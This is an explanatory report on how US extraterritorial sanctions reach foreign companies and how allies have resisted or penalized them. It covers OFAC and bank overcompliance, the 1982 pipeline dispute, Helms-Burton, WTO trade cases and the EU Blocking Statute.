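# Whether allies can resist or penalize US extraterritorial sanctions

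## How US sanctions reach companies in other countries

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to change the conduct of a foreign state, company or person. Most bind only the people and firms of the country that adopts them. The United States also uses its banks, market and technology to control what companies in other countries may sell and to whom, including companies in allied states whose governments permit the trade. Allies have objected since at least 1982. They have passed laws against the practice, built a payment channel to get around it and, more recently, given themselves the power to retaliate. How well these measures can work depends on how the sanctions operate.

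### Primary and secondary sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs most US sanctions. Its main tool is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. When OFAC lists a company, US persons must freeze any of its property they hold and may not deal with it. The list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and now has nearly 20,000, according to a research summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) sets out the "50 Percent Rule", under which a company is also blocked if listed persons own at least half of it, even if OFAC has never named it. Exporters therefore have to find out who owns their customers.

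Primary sanctions bind US persons and transactions with a US link. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. Most sanctions programmes do not cover foreign subsidiaries of US companies, but those on Cuba and Iran do. For everyone else, the US link is usually a dollar payment. An electronic dollar payment between two foreign companies needs a US bank to clear it, and a foreign company that sends a forbidden payment through that bank commits a separate offence by "causing" a US person to break the law.

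The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) of the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice gives examples of US sanctions reaching foreign companies. Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, paid about $6.1 million in 2022 to settle 2,958 apparent violations, after it had sent or received payments through US banks for shipments involving North Korea, Iran and Syria. Swedbank Latvia paid $3.4 million in 2023 because a customer had logged in to its online bank from a sanctioned territory and sent money through US banks. OFAC does not have to prove that a company knew what it was doing. The maximum civil fine under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in January 2025, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The two settlements averaged roughly $2,000 and $9,000 per violation, which firms of this size can absorb, so exclusion is a heavier threat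 than fines.

Secondary sanctions are US penalties on foreign persons for dealings that have no US link. Washington enforces them by threatening to cut off access to the US market and US banks. Congress first adopted them in 1996, in one law on Cuba and another on Iran and Libya. *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law* (Göcke 2026) explains that they now apply to dealings with Iran, Russia, Belarus and the occupied parts of Ukraine, and that the usual consequence of a breach is an administrative measure, at worst a place on the SDN List. OFAC acknowledges that its explicit use of secondary sanctions has become more common. Most of its other programmes also allow it to list a foreigner who gives "material support" to someone already listed, so foreigners can face the same threat under programmes that don't explicitly include secondary sanctions.

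### A refused payment, step by step

Suppose a German manufacturer sells pumps for €2 million to a buyer on OFAC's sanctions list but not the EU's. The pumps contain no US parts, no American has worked on the contract, and the price is in euros. US primary sanctions do not apply, and EU law permits the sale.

The buyer's bank sends the money to the manufacturer's bank in Frankfurt. Software there compares the names on the payment with sanctions lists, including OFAC's, and flags the buyer. A compliance officer then has to decide whether to credit the manufacturer's account.

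The officer is worried about the bank's correspondent account, which the Frankfurt bank holds with a large US bank so that it can send and receive dollars for all its customers. OFAC can forbid US banks to keep such an account open, or attach strict conditions to it. Pricing the pumps in euros offers no protection, because OFAC confirms in its guidance on the Russia programme that its power to sanction foreign banks extends to significant transactions in any currency. The Frankfurt bank would earn perhaps a few thousand euros on this payment but would put at risk the dollar business of every importer and exporter among its clients, so it sends the money back.

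The manufacturer can try a second bank, but that bank probably has a correspondent account too. OFAC could also treat the delivery of the pumps as material support and add the manufacturer itself to its sanctions list.

Banks are much less likely to have a dollar correspondent after the United States lists them. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that, among banks with at least one correspondent in any currency, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before listing to 28% after it. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. US listing doesn't explain all of the euro drop, because the EU and Britain often listed the same banks. Still, the listed banks also lost correspondents in Chinese yuan, which neither the EU nor the United States controls. Listing rarely cut a bank off completely, and many kept some indirect access through longer chains of intermediaries,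 at higher cost and risk. The dollar network is unusually concentrated, with ten banks accounting for 77% of it on a standard measure of how central each bank is, compared with 51% for the euro, so a few institutions under US supervision can shut out almost anyone.

Sanctions also hurt banks that are not listed. In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions expanded sharply between 2021 and 2025, unlisted banks lost dollar, euro and pound connections as well. This is one form of overcompliance, which means refusing business that sanctions permit because the risk or cost of checking is too high. S&P Global reported in March 2022 that European and US banks were likely to turn away even the Russian energy payments that governments had deliberately exempted. It compared this with Iran, where banks had stayed excessively cautious years after the EU lifted its sanctions. Researchers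 who studied German banks using Bundesbank data wrote in The Conversation that Germany's high labour costs and strict data protection laws make it more expensive to investigate clients.

Overcompliance is awkward for an allied government to fight because the bank's decision is commercial and there is no US order to contest.

### Why companies obey against their own government's wishes

A manufacturer with large US sales faces the bank's choice on a larger scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its annual profit is €10 million in the sanctioned country and €200 million in the United States. The company estimates a 5% chance that OFAC will list it if it keeps trading for another year, and it expects a listing to cost three years of US profit, or €600 million. Its own government forbids it to obey the US sanctions, as the EU's Blocking Statute does for certain US laws. The company estimates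 a 10% chance of a €1 million fine if it obeys them anyway.

| Invented figures | Obey the US sanctions | Keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost in the sanctioned country | €10 million | none |
| Expected loss of US profit | none | 5% of €600 million = €30 million |
| Expected fine at home | 10% of €1 million = €0.1 million | none |
| Total expected loss | €10.1 million | €30 million |

The company obeys the United States, and would do so at any chance of being put on the US sanctions list above about 1.7%. Its own government would need a fine of more than €200 million to change that decision if the chance of punishment stayed at 10%. A company with no US sales would obey its own government instead, provided that it could find a bank.

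Real decisions are probably more lopsided than this. Göcke notes that many non-US companies, especially banks, drop a partner that appears on the SDN List, so a listed company loses more than its US business. Few managers treat a small chance of ruin as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. For both reasons, the threat usually works without OFAC having to carry it out.

Courts in Europe can hold a company to a contract even when performing it risks US penalties. In *EU takes new approach to strengthen its economic sanctions* (2021), the law firm Freshfields describes a Dutch ruling that US extraterritorial sanctions do not excuse a company from performing a contract, and a French appeal ruling that they are unlawful and not binding in France. A manufacturer that cancels a contract to avoid US penalties may therefore owe its buyer damages at home, though some British and Swiss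 decisions have given more weight to the risk that companies face.

### Control through technology

The United States can also reach foreign companies through export controls, which do not depend on banks. One of these controls, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, covers goods made abroad that contain, or were made with, specified US technology. It can require a US licence for a shipment between two foreign countries even when no American takes part.

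A separate rule covers most foreign goods in which controlled US components make up more than 25% of the value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. The U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice say that "the law follows the goods". In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore arm agreed to pay a $300 million export-control penalty over unlicensed sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate had continued these sales after its two main competitors stopped. The US later used the same approach as the basis for its controls on chip-making tools.

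### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law generally expects a state to have some connection with conduct before regulating it. The least controversial connections are territory (the act takes place in the state) and nationality (the state's own citizen or company does it). Two others are more disputed. The effects doctrine allows a state to regulate acts abroad that have substantial consequences at home, as when foreign firms fix prices in its market. The protective principle allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions of government. The standard example is counterfeiting its currency.

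Dollar clearing gives the United States a territorial argument, because a US bank handles the payment. The sale of the pumps for euros has no such link. For secondary sanctions, according to Göcke, the United States reads territory very broadly and claims authority whenever a foreigner's conduct could affect US territory. That amounts to the effects doctrine with hardly any threshold. A protective argument looks stronger for sanctions aimed at a nuclear weapons programme than for those aimed at ordinary trade with Cuba. A simpler defence is that no state owes foreign banks the use of its financial system. This has some force, but it ignores why Washington cuts off access or threatens to, which is to make a foreign company follow a US rule in a transaction in which the United States has no part.

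The EU recognises territory and nationality as grounds for sanctions and has long rejected other grounds. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Communities replied that a state loses its authority over goods once they have left its territory, wherever they were made. According to Freshfields' summary, a study that the European Parliament published in November 2020 concluded that extraterritorial sanctions can hardly be justified under international law.

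### The EU's own measures against Russia

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU has moved much closer to the practice it condemns, a change Göcke traces through successive sanctions packages. In October 2022 the EU gave itself the power to freeze the assets of foreigners who help others circumvent its sanctions. In February 2023 it began restricting sales of sensitive goods to companies outside Russia that supported the Russian defence sector, first in Iran and later in China, India, Turkey and elsewhere, although their conduct was legal in those countries. It now also bans imports of some goods, such as steel products, made in third countries with Russian materials.

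Other measures work through contracts. Since December 2023, EU exporters of certain goods have had to forbid their foreign customers from re-exporting those goods to Russia and set a penalty for breach. In Göcke's view, a 2024 extension to trade secrets and other intellectual property amounts to a Foreign Direct Product Rule that private companies have to enforce. The EU has used its harshest powers sparingly, and as of March 2026 it had not used its power to ban exports of sensitive goods to an entire third country that lets them through to Russia. It adopted two more sanctions packages in April and July 2026, and PwC Legal's *The EU's 20th and 21st Russia Sanctions Packages* describes a shift from listing more persons towards disrupting payment channels and banking relationships.

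Göcke concludes that the EU no longer meets its own standard but uses a "trick" to appear to meet it, placing the legal duty on European companies and leaving them to impose it on foreigners. She still thinks the gravity of Russia's aggression appears to justify the measures, but warns that other powers will copy them.

In *Territorial Extension in EU Sanctions Law*, Manfredi (2026) defends the EU's sanctions, arguing that a measure is purely extraterritorial only if it has no relevant link to the state that adopts it. The EU's measures start from a link, such as a contract with a European exporter or a payment in euros, and then take account of conduct abroad. The EU's top court accepted similar reasoning in 2011, when it allowed the EU to charge airlines for the emissions of a whole flight because the aircraft took off or landed in Europe. Manfredi adds that the sanctions have safeguards,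 since they are temporary by design and some require a case-by-case assessment. The EU's official guidelines, as Manfredi quotes them, commit it only to avoiding extraterritorial measures "in breach of international law", so it can still adopt those it considers lawful.

This defence would also cover much US practice. If the EU can treat a euro payment as a sufficient link, the US can do the same with a dollar payment. The EU forbids its own companies to deal with listed foreign firms that use Russia's financial messaging system. That ban formally binds only Europeans, just as a US order to close a correspondent account formally binds only US banks. The EU can still object when the US penalizes a European company for a sale that is lawful in Europe and has no US link, and it can point out that its own measures mostly target evasion of its own sanctions. But it can no longer argue with much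 credibility that a state must never use access to its market to influence foreigners' dealings with third countries. This also matters legally, because what states do is part of the evidence for what customary international law allows.

### Resisting and penalizing

An ally that objects to US extraterritorial sanctions can resist them by keeping its own companies free to trade, or it can penalize the United States by imposing costs on it. Proposals often mix the two. The options in the European Parliament's 2020 study, as Freshfields lists them, include a broader blocking law, a better payment channel for Iran and a larger international role for the euro, all of which would help companies keep trading. Another option, barring some US-related transactions from SWIFT (the messaging network that banks use for cross-border payments), would penalize the United States.

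Resistance and penalties depend on different people. Resistance succeeds only if companies and their banks change their minds, since they decide whether the pumps are shipped and paid for. In the invented example, an ally would have to make obeying the sanctions cost the manufacturer more than €30 million, or make defying them much safer. A penalty changes Washington's incentives rather than the manufacturer's. It requires governments willing to face retaliation, and it can hurt the United States even if banks keep refusing the payments. But if the threat of a penalty persuades Washington to grant an exemption, the pumps are shipped.

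## Disputes that ended with US concessions, 1982–2014

Between 1982 and 2014, the United States made concessions in five disputes with allies or other trading partners that had defied it or threatened its exports. Two, over a Soviet gas pipeline and Cuba, concerned extraterritorial measures. The other three were trade disputes over steel, a tax break and cotton. These were unrelated to sanctions, but they offer the best evidence on whether foreign governments can penalize the United States. How much the foreign pressure mattered is debatable in all five cases.

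### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In 1981 Western European companies held contracts to supply equipment for a 3,500-mile gas pipeline from Siberia. Their governments wanted the gas to replace Middle Eastern oil, and they wanted the orders because Europe was in recession. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn hard currency for Moscow and give it leverage over Europe. Soviet gas was expected to meet about 30% of gas demand in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, though only 5 to 6% of Western Europe's total energy needs, according to estimates from the time cited by Nephew (2019) in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*.

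Poland's Communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981 and arrested the leaders of the Solidarity trade union. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and banned US exports of equipment for moving oil and gas. The ban covered General Electric's rotors, a key part of the turbines that move gas through pipelines. But European manufacturers already had some rotors, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that used US technology under licence, even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before any sanctions. The Foreign Direct Product Rule works in much the same way today.

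The June rules affected about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983). Nuovo Pignone of Italy had a $700 million contract, and John Brown of Scotland had one worth $104 million. Europeans also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had campaigned against an earlier grain embargo and would not bring it back.

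Nephew writes that European companies at first began to comply. Their governments then took the decision away from them. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a blocking law (one that forbids a state's own companies to obey specified foreign laws and denies those laws effect in its courts). Parliament had passed it largely in response to US antitrust suits, and it includes a limited form of clawback (the right to recover losses in a domestic court), covering the punitive part of damages awarded by a foreign court. On 2 August 1982 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered John Brown and three other companies, all of which had signed their contracts before the embargo, not to comply with it. He told the House of Lords that he had kept the order narrow to avoid escalating the dispute (Hansard 1982). By November ministers had given the same order to three more companies,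 according to a later list in Hansard (1993). Roderic Braithwaite, a British diplomat in Washington, said on US television that "British firms are not going to defy the British government" (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Soviet Pipeline Vote*).

France went further and on 23 August issued a requisition order that required Dresser-France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, to finish and deliver its compressors for the Soviet Union. French police supervised the loading of three compressors, which left port on 26 August. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the US Commerce Department responded two hours after the ship sailed, and by the end of the day it had cut Dresser-France off from all US exports of goods and technical data. By early October it had issued orders against five other companies, one French, one Italian, one British and two German.

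The European Commission sent Washington a legal protest arguing that a company takes its nationality from the country under whose law it was founded, and that goods and technology have no nationality, as Cogswell explains in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (1984). The US Supreme Court had used the same test for companies in June 1982, when it treated the US subsidiary of a Japanese firm as American. On 17 September 1982, a Dutch court decided *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, a Dutch company with a US parent, had refused to deliver seismic equipment for the Soviet Union because of the embargo. The court found that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale and ordered Sensor to deliver.

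In September the US administration eased the penalties, limiting them to oil and gas equipment. Perlow explains that officials feared a total ban would badly damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that even these limited orders would cost Dresser-France, John Brown and two other companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and would cost US companies about $600 million. John Brown could therefore have lost much more than its $104 million contract was worth, and it might well have obeyed Washington if it had been free to choose.

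Congress was split over the sanctions. Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House, represented an Illinois district where Caterpillar made pipelaying machines. He complained to the MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the Soviets were now buying them from Komatsu of Japan, and he backed a bill to lift the sanctions. The bill's opponents attached a condition that the president first certify that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on certain construction projects. The vote was 206 to 203, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 707* (1982).

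Reagan lifted both sets of controls on 13 November. He said in a radio address that an agreement with the allies had made them unnecessary (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the agreement, he said, the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, tighten controls on strategic goods, and work to harmonise their export credits. That afternoon a reporter suggested that he had caved in and that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing". Reagan denied it, according to a Reagan Library transcript. Within three hours of the address the French foreign ministry declared that France was not a party to the agreement, and President Mitterrand soon said the same, as reported in NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*. France had always maintained that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should drop them without getting anything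 in return.

The minutes of the National Security Council (1982) for 9 November give a more candid account of US motives. Secretary of State George Shultz thought the allied agreement was a good one. He also expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually, and thought it would look like failure if US sanctions were still in place when they did. Baldrige objected that controls on US companies alone would hand their business to European rivals. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some sanctions as leverage because he saw the deal as mostly "an agreement to consider an agreement".

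European defiance had created most of these American reasons. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the Soviets would most probably complete the project with 40 rotors from Alsthom-Atlantique, and that they would face serious difficulty only if they had to rely mainly on their own resources. The embargo might have caused a long delay if France had obeyed it. Weinberger pointed out that Alsthom had shown no sign of replacing General Electric in the four months since June, and that most observers thought it would need two years. But the administration was no longer willing to accept the political and commercial damage of waiting to find out.

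Resistance was easier in this dispute than it would be now. The governments had to protect only a few companies, which they could name in an order, and one of them, Alsthom-Atlantique, had recently become state property. The US penalty cut those companies off from US oil and gas equipment but did not extend to their banks, so a European bank that handled John Brown's payments had no reason to fear losing its dollar account.

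Washington also never gave up the principle that it could impose export controls abroad. Shultz told the council that a US official had refused to include in the agreement a European proposal for a joint study of extraterritoriality. In 1983 the House Foreign Affairs Committee estimated that the pipeline controls had led to the loss of more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs. It voted to take away the president's power to impose such controls abroad without new legislation, but Cogswell reports that the Senate did not agree. The law Congress passed in 1985 protected existing contracts from most new foreign-policy controls but left the extraterritorial power in place.

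### Cuba and the Helms-Burton Act, 1996–2019

The next serious dispute concerned Cuba, which the United States had embargoed since the early 1960s. In 1992 Congress barred foreign subsidiaries of US companies from trading with Cuba. Britain responded by forbidding everyone in the country to comply with the relevant US rules, whereas in 1982 it had named individual companies. Canada issued a similar order under its own blocking law, the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1985.

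Congress went much further in March 1996, after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft flown by a Cuban exile group. Title III of the Helms-Burton Act allowed US nationals to sue people or companies of any nationality that "trafficked" in property Cuba had confiscated since 1959. A hotel company that ran a resort on confiscated land could be sued in Florida for three times the value of the property. Title IV barred the executives and controlling shareholders of such companies from entering the United States, along with their spouses and minor children. The US soon applied Title IV to Sherritt International, a Canadian mining company. The Act also let the president suspend the right to sue under Title III for six months at a time.

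From January 1997 Canada refused to enforce Helms-Burton judgments in its courts and let Canadian companies sue those who had won such judgments to recover the money. It also raised the maximum fine for a company that obeyed the blocked US rules to C$1.5 million. Two months later Walmart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves to avoid breaching the US embargo. It put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate, even though its US parent risked a penalty at home. Canada is not known to have ever prosecuted a company under this law, so it is hard to say how much it protected firms that attracted less publicity. Some European and Mexican companies settled or left Cuba. The Italian telephone company STET agreed to pay about $25 million to the former US owner of Cuban telephone property, and the Mexican cement maker Cemex withdrew.

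The EU responded by bringing a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on disputes under the main global trade agreements, and by adopting the Blocking Statute in November 1996. The United States said that the Act was a matter of national security and that it would not take part in the WTO case. This gave both sides reasons to avoid a ruling. If the EU won, Congress might turn against the WTO, but a US victory would allow any government to defend trade restrictions by invoking security.

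The EU and the United States reached a truce in April 1997 and a fuller understanding in May 1998. The EU let its WTO case lapse and promised to deny loans, insurance and other public support to investments in illegally confiscated property. The Clinton administration promised to keep suspending Title III and to ask Congress for the power to waive the entry ban. It also waived sanctions on the French oil company Total for a $2 billion gas project in Iran. Congress never granted the power to waive the entry ban. The EU's promise on investment depended on that power, so that part of the understanding never came fully into force.

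European pressure probably turned a temporary suspension of Title III into a habit that three presidents kept up for more than 20 years. *Building Resilience Against Secondary Sanctions in an Increasingly Polarized World* (Mas Palacios, 2021) overstates the effect of that pressure by claiming that the Blocking Statute and the WTO case together forced Washington to reach an agreement and drop the sanctions affecting European companies. Clinton first suspended Title III in July 1996, before the Blocking Statute or a WTO panel existed. His administration had disliked Title III from the start, and he had signed the bill in an election year, when Florida's votes mattered and the country was angry about the downed aircraft. Still, EU foreign ministers had publicly listed possible countermeasures the day before that first suspension, and the Iran waiver probably would not have come without the threat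 of a case.

The law remained in force. In May 2019 the Trump administration let the suspension lapse, and US claimants began suing foreign companies. The EU had accepted a promise about how presidents would use their discretion, but a new president was free to use it differently.

### Steel tariffs, 2002–2003

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel. He planned to keep them for three years and called them safeguards, which are temporary tariffs that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports seriously harms an industry. The EU and seven other WTO members, including Japan and South Korea, challenged the tariffs.

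The EU also drew up a list of US goods worth about $2.2 billion a year on which it would raise tariffs if it won. It chose many of them by where they were produced, so that politicians in competitive states would hear from producers outside the steel industry. The list included citrus products from Florida, which had decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes, and textiles from the Carolinas.

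The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO cases, confirmed in November 2003 that the tariffs were illegal. The EU said it would start charging its duties on 15 December. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, about 16 months before they were due to expire.

Bush said that the tariffs had served their purpose and that economic conditions had changed, which was at least partly true. US steelmakers had merged and cut costs, while a weaker dollar and rising Chinese demand had pushed up world prices. Carmakers and other manufacturers that bought steel, many of them in Michigan and Ohio, had also lobbied against the tariffs from the start. An official US study put the net cost to the economy at only about $30 million a year, so Bush gave up little by ending them. But the EU's deadline, unlike these conditions, explains why he acted in the first week of December. It came less than a year before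 he faced re-election.

### The tax subsidy for exporters, 2000–2006

The dispute over US tax breaks for exporters shows more clearly what happens when a partner imposes penalties. US companies could exempt part of their export income from tax by passing sales through an offshore subsidiary. The WTO ruled in 2000 that this exemption was a banned export subsidy. Congress replaced it with a scheme that had much the same effect, and the EU won again in January 2002.

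If a government loses a WTO dispute and does not comply, the winner may ask to raise tariffs on its goods, and arbitrators decide how much trade the tariffs may cover. The WTO cannot fine the government or strike down its laws. In August 2002 arbitrators allowed the EU to charge duties of up to 100% on about $4 billion of US goods a year, by far the largest award until then.

The EU waited a year and a half before imposing extra tariffs. From 1 March 2004 it charged an additional 5% on a long list of goods such as jewellery, leather, paper and machinery, leaving out those for which European buyers depended heavily on US suppliers. The rate rose by one percentage point each month and would have stopped at 17% a year later. The last column below assumes that the EU kept importing the listed goods at a steady $4 billion a year.

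| Month in 2004 | Extra EU duty | Approximate duty for the month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | $17 million |
| April | 6% | $20 million |
| May | 7% | $23 million |
| June | 8% | $27 million |
| July | 9% | $30 million |
| August | 10% | $33 million |
| September | 11% | $37 million |
| October | 12% | $40 million |
| November | 13% | $43 million |
| December | 14% | $47 million |

On this assumption, the duties came to about $317 million over ten months, less than a tenth of what the arbitrators allowed for a full year. The monthly increase probably mattered more than the total. Exporters on the list could see that their costs would keep rising until Congress acted, and the low starting rate gave Washington little excuse to retaliate.

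Congress repealed the tax break in October 2004, phasing it out over two years, and the EU suspended its duties from January 2005. The repeal exempted some older contracts, so the EU went back to the WTO, won, and prepared to restore the duties at 14%. Congress removed the exemption in May 2006.

The 2004 law also contained about $140 billion in new corporate tax cuts over ten years, which gave Congress a strong domestic reason to pass it. Congress made sure that US business did not suffer by giving many companies that lost the old benefit a new one. But it had been free to make this trade since 2000, and did so only after EU duties had been rising for months and had made the old law too expensive to keep.

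### Brazil's cotton case, 2002–2014

Brazil had a harder task than the EU because it imported much less from the United States. It complained to the WTO in 2002 that US subsidies to cotton growers depressed world prices, and won in 2005. Washington made some changes, but the WTO found them inadequate. In 2009, arbitrators set a formula for retaliation that came to about $829 million for 2010.

Tariffs on that scale would have raised costs for Brazilian manufacturers, so the arbitrators also allowed Brazil to suspend US intellectual property rights and access for US services once the annual amount passed a threshold. Brazil planned to apply about $591 million of the total to goods and $238 million to services and intellectual property. It could have let Brazilian firms copy US medicines or show US films without paying. This would have cost Brazil little while threatening some of the industries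 with the most influence in Washington, none of which had a stake in cotton.

Brazil announced that its tariffs would begin on 7 April 2010. On 6 April, the two governments reached an interim deal in which the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers until Congress passed a new farm law. The United States stopped paying in late 2013, and Brazil again prepared to retaliate. In October 2014, after Congress had changed the cotton programme, the United States paid a further $300 million and Brazil dropped the case. The payments totalled about $800 million.

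For four years Washington paid Brazilian farmers so that it could go on subsidising American ones. The payments were a real cost to the United States, but they also let it avoid compliance. Congress would have had to write a new farm law at about this time anyway, and budget pressure had already made some of the old subsidies unpopular. Brazil probably influenced what Congress did about cotton, but it had much less influence over US farm policy in general.

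### How far foreign pressure explains the concessions

In each dispute the foreign governments had a legal position they could share. The WTO had ruled in three of them. In 1982 the Europeans had no international judgment, but the Commission's protest, the British and French orders and the Dutch decision all rested on the same view of jurisdiction. Over Cuba they had a pending complaint and a joint statute. A shared legal position helped mostly within Europe, because a government reluctant to confront Washington could say it was applying the law. A WTO ruling also set a limit on retaliation and made it difficult for the United States to retaliate in turn.

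The stakes for the United States were also modest. No president believed that national security depended on steel tariffs or cotton subsidies. The pipeline came closest to being a security issue, but the Soviets were expected to complete it anyway. And in every case some powerful Americans wanted their government to give way. Even if the same allies took the same steps, they would find it much harder to win concessions on sanctions aimed at a nuclear programme or at China's access to advanced chips.

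Washington arguably settled each dispute for its own reasons, but foreign governments had helped create the domestic pressure in all but the Cuba case. There, Clinton had suspended the lawsuits before the Europeans had done much. Baldrige would not have worried about losing General Electric's customers to Alsthom if France had obeyed the embargo, and US drug companies had no reason to care about cotton until Brazil threatened their patents. The timing also suggests that foreign pressure mattered, because Washington moved 11 days before the EU's steel duties were due and one day before Brazil's.

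The United States does not always give way when it loses a dispute. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case over US restrictions on internet gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend US intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. Antigua has never used this power, and the United States has never complied. Antigua's ruling was at least as clear as Brazil's, but Antigua couldn't threaten enough US trade for Congress to care. The five disputes in which Washington gave way therefore show what allies have achieved under good conditions, but are weak evidence of how often challenges succeed.

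### The end of the Appellate Body

The WTO procedure that produced three of these concessions no longer works against the United States. The Appellate Body needed three members to hear a case. US administrations of both parties complained that it exceeded its powers, and Washington blocked new appointments until only one member was left on 11 December 2019.

A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The WTO may not adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and without adoption there is no deadline for compliance and no right to retaliate. The United States filed such appeals in January 2023, after WTO panels ruled against its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. In October 2020 the EU still obtained one more large award, worth about $4 billion a year, over US subsidies to Boeing, but only because the Appellate Body had decided the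 main issues before it stopped work. The EU imposed duties that November, and the two sides agreed to a five-year truce in June 2021.

The EU, Canada and other WTO members have set up an alternative appeal system, which the United States has not joined. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when a losing government blocks a final ruling. Allies can still raise tariffs on US goods, but without a final ruling they must now decide the amount themselves and defend it to their own reluctant members. Washington can treat those tariffs as a new hostile act and respond with its own, which it had little legal room to do in 2004.

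## The EU Blocking Statute, its rules and its use since 2018

The EU can resist US sanctions without a WTO ruling. Its main instrument is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to obey certain US laws. The EU had little need for it while US presidents kept suspending lawsuits under the Helms-Burton Act. But in May 2018 the United States left the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and announced that it would restore secondary sanctions on companies trading there.

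### What the statute requires

The statute, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), has twelve articles and an annex. Article 1 limits it to the foreign laws named in the annex, so it does not apply to other US sanctions, however far they reach. The original list covered US laws and regulations on Cuba, as well as the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, under which anyone who invested more than $40 million in a year in Iran's or Libya's oil industry risked sanctions.

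At first only the Council, where the member states' governments vote, could add a law to the statute's list. Since a 2014 amendment, the Commission has been able to do so by a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects, normally within two months, so no single government can veto an addition.

Under Article 11, the statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, EU nationals who live there, and most other people while they are working there. The German subsidiary of a US company counts as a European company, but its US parent does not.

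Under Article 2, anyone whose economic or financial interests are harmed by a listed law must tell the Commission within 30 days. In a company, the directors and managers are responsible for this.

Article 4 forbids courts and authorities in the EU to recognise or enforce foreign decisions based on the listed laws. If a court in Florida orders a Spanish hotel company to pay damages under Helms-Burton, the winner cannot collect them from the company's property in Spain, but can still try to collect from the company's property in the United States. Article 4 is probably the most dependable part of the statute, because it works without the company taking any risk.

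Article 5 prohibits European companies from complying with a listed law "actively or by deliberate omission", whether directly or through a subsidiary. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The updated version of the EU blocking regulation enters into force* (2018), notes that the Commission treats even a request for a US licence as a form of compliance. A company must therefore ask the Commission for permission before applying to OFAC for a licence.

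The same article lets the Commission authorize a company to comply with the US law, fully or in part, if defying it would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. A committee of national representatives gives its opinion on each draft decision. Rules adopted in 2018 list factors for the Commission to consider, including whether US authorities are already investigating the company, how close its links to the United States are, and whether it could limit the damage in some other way. The ban still applies while the company waits for a decision.

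Article 6 provides clawback, which lets a European company sue whoever caused its losses by applying a listed law. A court can seize and sell the defendant's assets in the EU, including shares in European companies. This suits the Cuban cases, where a private claimant has won money in a US court and may own assets in Europe. It is much less useful against the Iran sanctions, because the US Treasury usually causes the damage and state immunity generally protects a government from being sued abroad over its official acts. A company might try to sue the bank that dropped it, but then one European company would be compensating another for losses caused by the bank's fear of US sanctions.

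Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states, requiring only that they be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". In Germany the maximum fine for breaking the compliance ban is €500,000. The pump manufacturer in the first section's invented example would have complied with the US sanctions unless the fine exceeded €200 million.

### The 2018 update and the companies that left Iran

The European Commission added the restored US sanctions on Iran to the Blocking Statute's annex in a regulation that took effect on 7 August 2018, the day the first of them returned. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the regulation also covered the second set, which was due in November and targeted oil and banking. The Commission describes the update as part of its support for the nuclear agreement. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for trade, and the EU wanted to show that it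 could still deliver it.

Most large companies left anyway. In July 2017 the French oil company Total had signed a contract for a $4.8 billion project to develop part of South Pars, a giant Iranian gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would withdraw unless Washington gave it a waiver, like the one Clinton had granted for an earlier phase of the same field. It explained that US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, that Americans held over 30% of its shares, and that it had more than $10 billion of capital invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total did not receive a waiver and withdrew.

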